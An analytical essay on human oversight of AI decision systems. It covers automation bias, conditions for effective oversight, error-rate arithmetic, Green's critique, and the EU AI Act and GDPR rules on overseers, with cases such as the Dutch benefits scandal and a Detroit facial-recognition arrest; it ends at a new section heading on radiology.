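# Whether Human Oversight Duties Work When the Overseer Misunderstands the AI System

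## What an overseer must know and be able to do

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can monitor the system and disregard, correct or stop it. Lawmakers, hospitals, online platforms and public agencies adopt it to guard against errors that remain after development. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Oversight depends on a person who may have a limited or mistaken understanding of what the system does.

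In the Dutch childcare benefit system, for example, an algorithm scored people for fraud risk and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. A civil servant had to review each flagged person by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information on why the system had produced a high score. The reviewer could read the family's papers but could not tell whether the score reflected something odd in the claim, a wrong entry in a database or the claimant's nationality. The reviewer therefore had to approve or reject the score without being able to check it.

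This civil servant knew the case but not the system. An overseer can easily have one kind of knowledge without the other. A doctor, for example, may know a lot about a patient but almost nothing about how often the diagnostic software misses a fracture.

The operator, or overseer, is the person who monitors a system or reviews its outputs. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, which in the Dutch case was the benefits authority. The AI Act uses "operator" differently. In its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the word is a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain, and does not mean the individual who monitors the system.

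In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller working definition of oversight as a deliberate activity in which people explicitly assigned by an organisation monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for action. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so signing a form is not effective oversight unless it reduces harm.

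The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The AI Act describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) considers that wording legally convenient but scientifically simplified, since technical, psychological, social and organisational causes all contribute.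 A mistaken picture of the system is only one of these causes, but an organisation can address it, and the safety report lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies.

### Ways of misunderstanding a system

An overseer can be wrong about a system in several respects, and a correction of one mistake may leave the others in place.

The most familiar mistake is misjudging how accurate the system is. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a field study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. People also make the opposite mistake and discount sound advice.

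An overseer may know a system's average accuracy and still misjudge where its errors occur. Facial recognition, for example, has been markedly less accurate on Black faces. An officer who knows only the overall figure will trust every match equally, including those that most need checking.

Mistakes about input data are harder to notice. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the risk score that the county gives these workers. The score summarizes hundreds of items of administrative data, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. It does not include the caller's account, which reaches the worker separately. A worker who thought the score already reflected the call would give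 the caller's account too little weight. One who did not know that the score uses criminal records might read those records and count the same facts twice.

An overseer must also know what the output means. The Allegheny score estimates how likely the children are to have later adverse outcomes, which Green specifies as removal from the home within two years. It does not estimate whether the present allegation is true. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and sentencing, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, and arrest depends on policing as well as conduct. A judge could know exactly how well COMPAS predicts arrest and still misuse it by reading the score as a measure of dangerousness.

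Finally, an overseer may not know what an override does. A caseworker may think an advisory score is binding, or that rejected outputs go back to the provider for correction when in fact nobody collects them.

General training does not cover any of these points. The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and opportunities. An overseer could have all of these and still not know what goes into the score they are reviewing.

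### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and a psychologist, takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It then derives four conditions that a person must meet to serve that purpose.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The requirements depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. A "pseudo-option" does not count. Examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where the overseer's actions have no effect by default.

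Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation to achieve the purpose of the oversight. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do, but this knowledge need not be perfect.

Self-control means the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or tedium can remove it. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, nobody in that job has the self-control it requires.

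An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard to other interests. A racist overseer of an admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control and use all of them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

Each of the five mistakes directly breaks the overseer's epistemic access and affects the other conditions less directly. An overseer with a false belief about overrides may lack causal power without realizing it, as when someone feels fully in charge but has a stop button that does not work. The overseer may also fail to use real power, as when a caseworker never overrides a score for fear of breaking a rule that does not exist. Overestimating the system's accuracy wears down self-control over time, even in an overseer who starts with good intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system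 performs well, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness", which they treat as a failure of self-control or of intention.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection and ask whether the relevant information is available to overseers, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The Dutch reviewers lacked the relevant information because they were never given the reasons for the score, and training could not have supplied those reasons. The London officers seem to have misinterpreted the information they had, a problem that training or feedback on past matches might have reduced.

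The four conditions also bear on blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It follows that an overseer who lacked sufficient knowledge of the system was not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk. This conclusion is more attractive for the Dutch civil servant than for a reviewer who lacks knowledge after skipping the training, but the definition excuses both. Many people would ask whose fault the ignorance was, which the definition does not consider. Sterz and colleagues also warn against applying it in law, where definitions of responsibility differ between fields and countries.

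Another limit is that the four conditions are a definition reached by argument. The authors leave it largely to empirical research to establish which practical measures promote which condition. An organisation could tick off all four and still not know how many errors its reviewers catch unless it counts them.

### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose a system gives a wrong output in a share *e* of cases. Call *c* the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs for which the final decision, after human review, is right. Call *f* the false override rate, the share of correct outputs for which the final decision is wrong. Errors then reach the final decision by two routes. Some are system errors that the reviewer lets through, and some are correct outputs that the reviewer spoils:

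final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The catch rate counts correct final decisions rather than overrides, because a reviewer can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, a system errs in 5%, and reviewers spoil 2% of the correct outputs. The system therefore produces 500 wrong outputs, and the reviewers turn 190 of the 9,500 correct ones into errors. They have to catch more than 190 of the 500 wrong outputs, or 38%, before review lowers the error rate. If they catch 45%, they remove 225 errors, and the final error rate is 4.65%. If they catch 20%, they remove only 100, and the final error rate is 5.9%, compared with 5% without review.

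In general, review lowers the error rate only if *c* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. This threshold rises steeply as the system improves. The following figures show the rise for reviewers who spoil 2% of correct outputs.

| System error rate | Catch rate above which review helps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | none is high enough |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every system error would leave an error rate of 1.98%, almost double the system's own. Occasional needless corrections do little harm when the system is poor but a great deal when it is good.

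An overseer who overrates the system will tend to override it less, which lowers both *c* and *f* in the formula. One who underrates it will tend to override it more, which raises both. For a system that errs in 5% of cases, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*, so a general shift towards trust or suspicion is unlikely to be enough. The overseer has to tell wrong outputs from right ones. It helps to know where the system tends to fail, what data it used and what its output means, which a warning to "be careful" does not explain.

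The formula counts all errors alike, although a missed brain haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary scan. It also treats the three rates as independent, but people check a more reliable system less, so *c* may fall as *e* falls. Finally, it compares human review only with the system alone, while a deployer may also want to know whether the person would have done better without the system. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only when the person and the system together outperform either one alone.

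That demanding case appears to be uncommon. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. If the person is better than the system, a combination can do worse than the person alone and still improve on the system. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses where the AI outperformed the people. In those studies human involvement made the results worse than the system's own, as the arithmetic predicts for an accurate system and an imperfect reviewer.

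### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, has made the most systematic case that governments rely on oversight without grounds. It has four steps:

1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do the overseeing that these policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe to adopt, and so legitimise them.
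4. The policies also shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

Green first surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a human decision-maker keeps discretion. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, and ten concern American risk assessment tools chosen because they were controversial. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of policy exist than of how common each kind is.

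Green's argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot do the job, which Green defends separately for each kind of policy. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve everything. Discretion does not help if people use it badly, and Green cites experiments in which participants followed inaccurate predictions and departed from accurate ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions often override a recommendation to release a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. On "meaningful" input, Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations, transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors, and automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

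This evidence is broad, but the studies measure different things. Those of judges show disagreement with the tool and racial disparity. They cannot fully measure how many of the tool's errors judges catch, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Some of the experiments used laypeople, and Green acknowledges a contrary result from Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues, who read much of the same literature, call the findings mixed and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what it requires. The evidence better supports the claim that people usually fail at oversight under present arrangements than the claim that they cannot do it. Green allows for this, describing the upper limit of oversight as an open empirical question and naming some promising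 designs, such as having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. A structural doubt remains, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the quality of the predictions.

Green's main example of legitimation is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court knew of the tool's criticisms, required that a list of them accompany the score, and relied on judicial discretion to handle any remaining problems. It upheld the sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this. There is no reason to show a judge the score unless it may change the sentence. If it may, its flaws matter and judges have to correct for them, but their ability to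 do so is in doubt.

An arrest in Detroit shows how responsibility can be shifted to the people who use a system. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leadership had chosen to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone".

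The formula unexpectedly supports Green here. When a system is wrong 96% of the time, almost any review is an improvement. But even if investigators rejected nine in ten false matches, about ten false matches would remain for every hundred matches the system produced. Oversight can therefore pass the test of lowering the error rate and still leave a system that no police force should use.

Green also argues that better oversight would not remove the problem of responsibility, because a dependable reviewer would make it even harder to hold leaders to account for adopting the system. This argument does not depend on the claim that people cannot oversee these systems. It is also the part of Green's case that is hardest to reconcile with Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer with real power and knowledge is responsible, but shares that responsibility with a deployer who had the same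 power and knowledge. On their view, it is fair to hold such an overseer partly to account, but it would be unfair to hold the Dutch civil servant to account in the same way. Green's remedy is to make agencies publicly justify an algorithm and its proposed oversight before they adopt it.

### Evidence of oversight and evidence of blame

Evidence that oversight works has to show that reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know the correct answers, deliberately include some wrong outputs, and compare the reviewers' final decisions with the outputs. If only one group of reviewers gets better information about the system, the difference in *c* and *f* between the groups measures how much that information helps. Workplace records can serve the same purpose when the correct answer is later established, as when a biopsy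 settles a diagnosis, but often it never is. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the unbiased true outcome, and therefore to prove that automation bias occurred.

Other records are weaker evidence of effective oversight than they seem. Training certificates and working stop buttons show that some conditions for oversight are in place. A count of overrides shows that reviewers disagree with the system, and British and European data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. But the count includes both correct and mistaken overrides. In the example with the 5% error rate, the reviewers who caught 20% of errors would have looked diligent from their override log, even though they made more wrong corrections than right ones.

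Evidence about blame comes from different records: court judgments, disciplinary files, contracts between providers and deployers, compensation payments, and public statements after a failure. These show who bore the consequences, but not whether that person could have caught the error. Experiments on catch rates, in turn, do not show who would have been held responsible for the missed errors.

A few kinds of evidence can help answer both questions. One is an investigation of a single failure that establishes what the overseer knew about the system, whether anything on the screen revealed the error, what an override would have done, and who then faced sanctions. The public account of the Detroit arrest covers the sanctions well, and Green describes the match as clearly incorrect, which suggests that a careful officer could have caught it. But the account omits what the investigators understood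 about the system's accuracy when they relied on the match.

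## The EU AI Act's human oversight rules

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer, which must assign suitable people to oversee it. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, and the earliest now start in December 2027, so no court has had to decide what they require.

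### What the provider must build

Paragraph 1 of Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Much of the legal argument about the Article depends on what "effectively" means.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Oversight therefore cannot legally replace those requirements. The provider must also consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and it could easily foresee staff treating an advisory score as a final decision.

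Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company selling diagnostic software might display the system's uncertainty on screen and specify that a second doctor should read certain scans.

Paragraph 4 contains most of the detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

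- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

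Points (a) and (c) cover most of what the Dutch civil servant in the childcare benefit scandal lacked. Points (d) and (e) give the overseer power over the system. But the list does not address an overseer who can override a score without knowing whether the override reaches the provider or only changes one file. It also does not cover an overseer who does not want to reduce the risk.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) also notes that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of sending emails, executing financial transactions and modifying live databases. If such actions are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing them afterwards is not enough, because a right to "reverse" the output does little once,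 for example, an email has been sent.

Paragraph 4 omits many of the details needed to apply it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns it into questions for checking a hiring system, including who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place, what information the overseer receives in each case, and how overseers learn of anomalies. The Article leaves the answers to providers and deployers.

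Some of the missing information comes from the instructions for use that Article 13 requires providers to deliver. These must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limitations, how to interpret its output and the oversight measures under Article 14. Article 11 also requires providers to prepare technical documentation, including expected accuracy for specific groups of people. This documentation is for public authorities and the bodies that assess products, although Laux and Ruschemeier take the requirement to suggest that providers tell deployers how a system should perform. An overseer would normally have to learn about weak performance on a particular group from the instructions, which need to cover it only where appropriate.

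### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support. The Act does not define these words. "Support" could plausibly include enough time for each case, which would matter more to many overseers than another training course.

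The deployer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. An office that notices a pattern of strange scores must therefore act on it, even if no individual reviewer caught an error.

| Duty | Who owes it | Provision |
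|---|---|---|
| Design a system that people can oversee effectively | Provider | Article 14 |
| Supply adequate instructions for use | Provider | Article 13 |
| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Deployer | Article 26(2) |
| Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if necessary | Deployer | Article 26(1) and (5) |
| Support staff in developing AI literacy | Both | Article 4 |

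These provisions place no duty on an employee who oversees a system, so an employee who misses an error does not breach Article 14 or Article 26. The employer may still discipline that person, a professional body may investigate, and an injured party may sue for negligence. But the Act's definition of a deployer includes a "natural person" who uses a system professionally, so a doctor with a one-person practice could be both deployer and overseer, and would then owe the Article 26 duties personally.

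A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to inform the new one, where relevant, about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

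*Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance reference from myctrl.tools, lists a penalty of €15 million or 3% of global turnover for breaches of Article 14. For companies slightly larger than a small or medium-sized enterprise, the amendment caps the fine at the lower of the two. Member states decide how far to fine their own public bodies, so the penalty may have little effect on a benefits office.

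Different authorities may also enforce the provider's design duties and the deployer's oversight duties. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office has this power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. If a city government bought such a system to assess benefit claims, the AI Office would examine the system's design, while a national authority would examine how the city chose and trained its overseers, and each could attribute a failure to the part the other examines.

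### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This duty falls first on the provider, which must choose oversight measures that ensure these checks happen.

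The benefit of requiring two checkers depends on whether they work "separately". Suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If they make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only 9%. If they see the same misleading image, or the second checker knows that the first has approved it, the figure could stay close to 30%. Requiring both to agree also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of true matches, the pair will reject almost 10%, because one refusal is enough. That is reasonable if the alternative is arresting the wrong person.

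Police may be exempt from the rule requiring two separate checks, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police who search recorded footage remain subject to Article 26(10), which bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the output. Ben Green considered this kind of rule the easiest to satisfy on paper. Police must also get authorisation for such searches, within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are using the system to make a first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. A search like the one that led to the Detroit arrest might therefore require neither a second check nor authorisation.

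### What changed in July 2026

The amending regulation changed when Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. The EU said it made the change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), such as hiring, benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
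| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market | Only after a significant design change |

The exemption in the last row could matter for a long time. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. The exemption covers "operators", which the Act defines broadly, so it frees deployers from Article 26 as well as providers from Article 14.

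Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted deeper cuts to its requirements. For someone worried about weak oversight, the limited changes are mildly reassuring, because the written requirements have survived.

#### AI literacy and competence

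The exception is Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

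On its face, the new sentence does not weaken Article 26(2). It limits only the obligation in Article 4, and a general rule about all staff would not normally override a specific one about overseers. The two provisions also concern different things, because a person can be AI-literate without understanding a particular system. In one trial, physicians who had completed AI-literacy training still made more diagnostic errors when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions. A deployer should therefore not be able to defeat a complaint about an incompetent overseer by citing Article 4.

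The change to Article 4 may still do harm in some cases. Article 26(2) sets standards only for the people assigned to oversight, and the deployer chooses who they are. An office could name a manager as the overseer while twenty clerks read the scores and act on them. The manager would need competence under Article 26(2), but the office could argue that for the clerks it owed only the softer duty in Article 4. A court might reject this argument if the clerks were doing the real checking, but the argument would have been less useful under the old Article 4.

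#### Medical AI

The amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, but kept medical devices in it. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives medical devices as an example of products for which the obligations start on 2 August 2028. Annex III, to which the earlier date applies, separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients.

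Article 14 may not apply in full to every device. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to those products. Article 26 is not included, so a hospital would keep its duty to assign competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duty to design devices for human oversight.

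The rules leave a larger gap for general-purpose chatbots. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so a doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot for a diagnosis would generally be using a system the rules do not cover. A hospital that adapted the chatbot for diagnosis could itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Proving that an overseer was unaware

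Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions one. The legislative history does not explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final preamble omits this warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the provider is the wrong organisation to bear the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, or at least should not bear it alone, because the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect how far people rely on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it plausible to read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the deployer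 must also enable awareness as far as it controls the causes.

They also expect some providers to add only a notice about automation bias. A provider anxious to comply could instead display so many warnings about sound outputs that overseers start rejecting those outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal law, but a single wrong approval proves little, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists usually demonstrate a bias by studying many decisions under experimental conditions, and re-enacting an oversight process for a lawsuit would probably be too slow and expensive. There is also no standard test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable route for now. An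 expert could examine what information the overseers received and check time stamps for signs that their attention had lapsed.

Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which helps with oversight. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can meet the literal requirements of the record-keeping duty without supporting oversight. For example, a log might show that a clerk approved a score after four seconds, but it would not show what the clerk thought the score meant.

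Sometimes the parties will disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If the overseer lets the result stand, a court must decide whether the result was unfair before it can call this automation bias.

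These difficulties are serious, but they affect some breaches more than others. Article 14(4) is about what the provider's system enables. A provider that said nothing about over-reliance and preselected the "accept" button would struggle to defend its design, whatever any reviewer was thinking. A breach is harder to establish when the provider gives a warning that does not work. Laux and Ruschemeier would hold the provider responsible there as well, because the Article demands effective oversight. Their reading is demanding, since the text says only "enabled", and it would oblige providers to find out whether their measures change behaviour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations. Showing that a warning works would require an empirical evaluation,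 because a checklist could confirm only that the warning exists.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They doubt that standards bodies will require an experiment for every oversight scheme. The delay in those standards was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

### Melanie Fink's critique and the case for Article 14

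Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the chapter organises the requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. Fink is concerned that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure.

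Fink also doubts that checking outputs is the right job for a person. People are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision and make sure the procedure is fair. She therefore wants an organisation to define the goal of oversight in advance and match it to a task people can do well. Article 14 does not fit this advice well. Its stated aim is to reduce risk, and point (a) expects overseers to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, which is close to the task Fink thinks people do badly.

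She also warns that organisations may use the overseer as an excuse to relax other safeguards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports the argument that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* objects to the Act on related grounds, arguing that oversight remains a necessary safeguard but that the current idea of it rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment and institutional responsibility.

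Article 14 requires more than a human's presence for oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system's operation and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must approve every decision but clicks through without judgment does not meet this definition, and may protect people less well than someone who monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. The Act also places its duties on the organisations that design systems and staff offices, so an unprepared overseer is evidence against them. If the Act had applied to the Dutch benefit system, the first legal question would have been why the civil servant received a score without reasons.

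A company also cannot escape the other safeguards just by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as quoted by Data Protection Report, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". The weak spot is Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the Act's list that pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewer may over-rely on the system anyway, and that providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. Providers must still document that assessment and show it to authorities on request.

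The defence is weaker on results. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges how hard it is to set a threshold for effectiveness without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and no limit on needless overrides, so an office could call its review effective even if the review increased the total number of errors. As drafted, the Article works better for identifying the responsible organisation than for ensuring that someone catches the errors.

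### When a human step is only nominal

Until December 2027, the more important rule for many automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with adequate safeguards. The Digital Services Act similarly bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

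The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and a bank decided whether to lend. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, the final decision legally counts as automated if it was decisively based on the automated one, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise.

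Under the judgment, the test is therefore what determined the outcome in the process as a whole, while Article 14 concerns whether people could have intervened. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply fully with Articles 14 and 26(2) and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. For example, a competent, well-trained loan officer with an excellent interface may still follow the score every time.

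Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to show whether a person really made a decision. Constant agreement with a score is suspicious, but a conscientious reviewer will also often agree with an accurate score. A finding that a decision was automated does not establish whether it was correct, but it can give the affected person procedural rights. Where the decision rests on the contract or consent exception, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. This kind of intervention is close to the role that Fink thinks people can perform well.

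### A misread score at an employment office

Suppose that in 2029 a public employment office uses an AI system to help decide who gets a place on a training course for people who would otherwise struggle to find work. The provider first sold the system in 2028, so the new rules apply. The system gives each jobseeker a score from 0 to 100, estimating their chance of finding work within six months without help. A clerk thinks the score measures suitability for the course, turns away a woman with a score of 20 and gives the place to a man with a score of 85. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists employment and essential services among the eight areas in Annex III, and a score that governs access to public support would probably count as high-risk.

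Suppose the manual was unclear and called the number an "employment potential score" without explaining it. The provider has probably breached Article 13, and also Article 14(4)(c), because the system did not enable the clerk to interpret the output correctly. The office followed the instructions it had. Its position would be worse if supervisors had noticed that the clerks disagreed about what the score meant and kept using the system anyway, because the office has its own duties to monitor the system and assign competent people.

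Suppose instead that the manual is clear, but the office assigned the clerk to oversee the system without any training. The office has breached Article 26(2), and the provider has a good defence. The result is the same if the office offered a course and the clerk did not attend, because Article 26(2) requires the office to assign overseers who have the necessary training. The office should have waited until the clerk completed it. The office might discipline the clerk, but that would not cure its own breach.

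Suppose the manual is clear and the clerk has completed good training, but still misreads the score late on a busy afternoon. There may well be no breach of the Act, because its oversight rules govern the conditions under which people work and do not guarantee that every decision will be right. An investigator should still ask whether the clerk had enough time for each case, because the office must provide "necessary support". The investigator could also check how often other clerks make the same mistake. If many trained people misread the score, perhaps because the screen shows high numbers in green, the design may fail Article 14 despite the clear manual. If only this clerk did, no one else can be held responsible under the Act, and any sanction is likely to come from the employer.

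In all three situations the woman has lost her place. The office must tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about her, which at least gives her a reason to ask about the score. Product liability law, which member states must update by 9 December 2026, may help some people injured by a defective system, but a lost course place is an unlikely claim. The GDPR looks more likely to help her. If the clerk turned her away based only on the score, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the decision was automated, even though the clerk understood the score backwards. The office would then have to show that a law authorised it to decide this way and that adequate safeguards were in place.

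## Radiologists shown wrong AI suggestions

The AI Act calls for overseers who know a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Radiology provides some of the most direct evidence of what happens when they do not, because biopsies and years of follow-up can establish which patients had a disease.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

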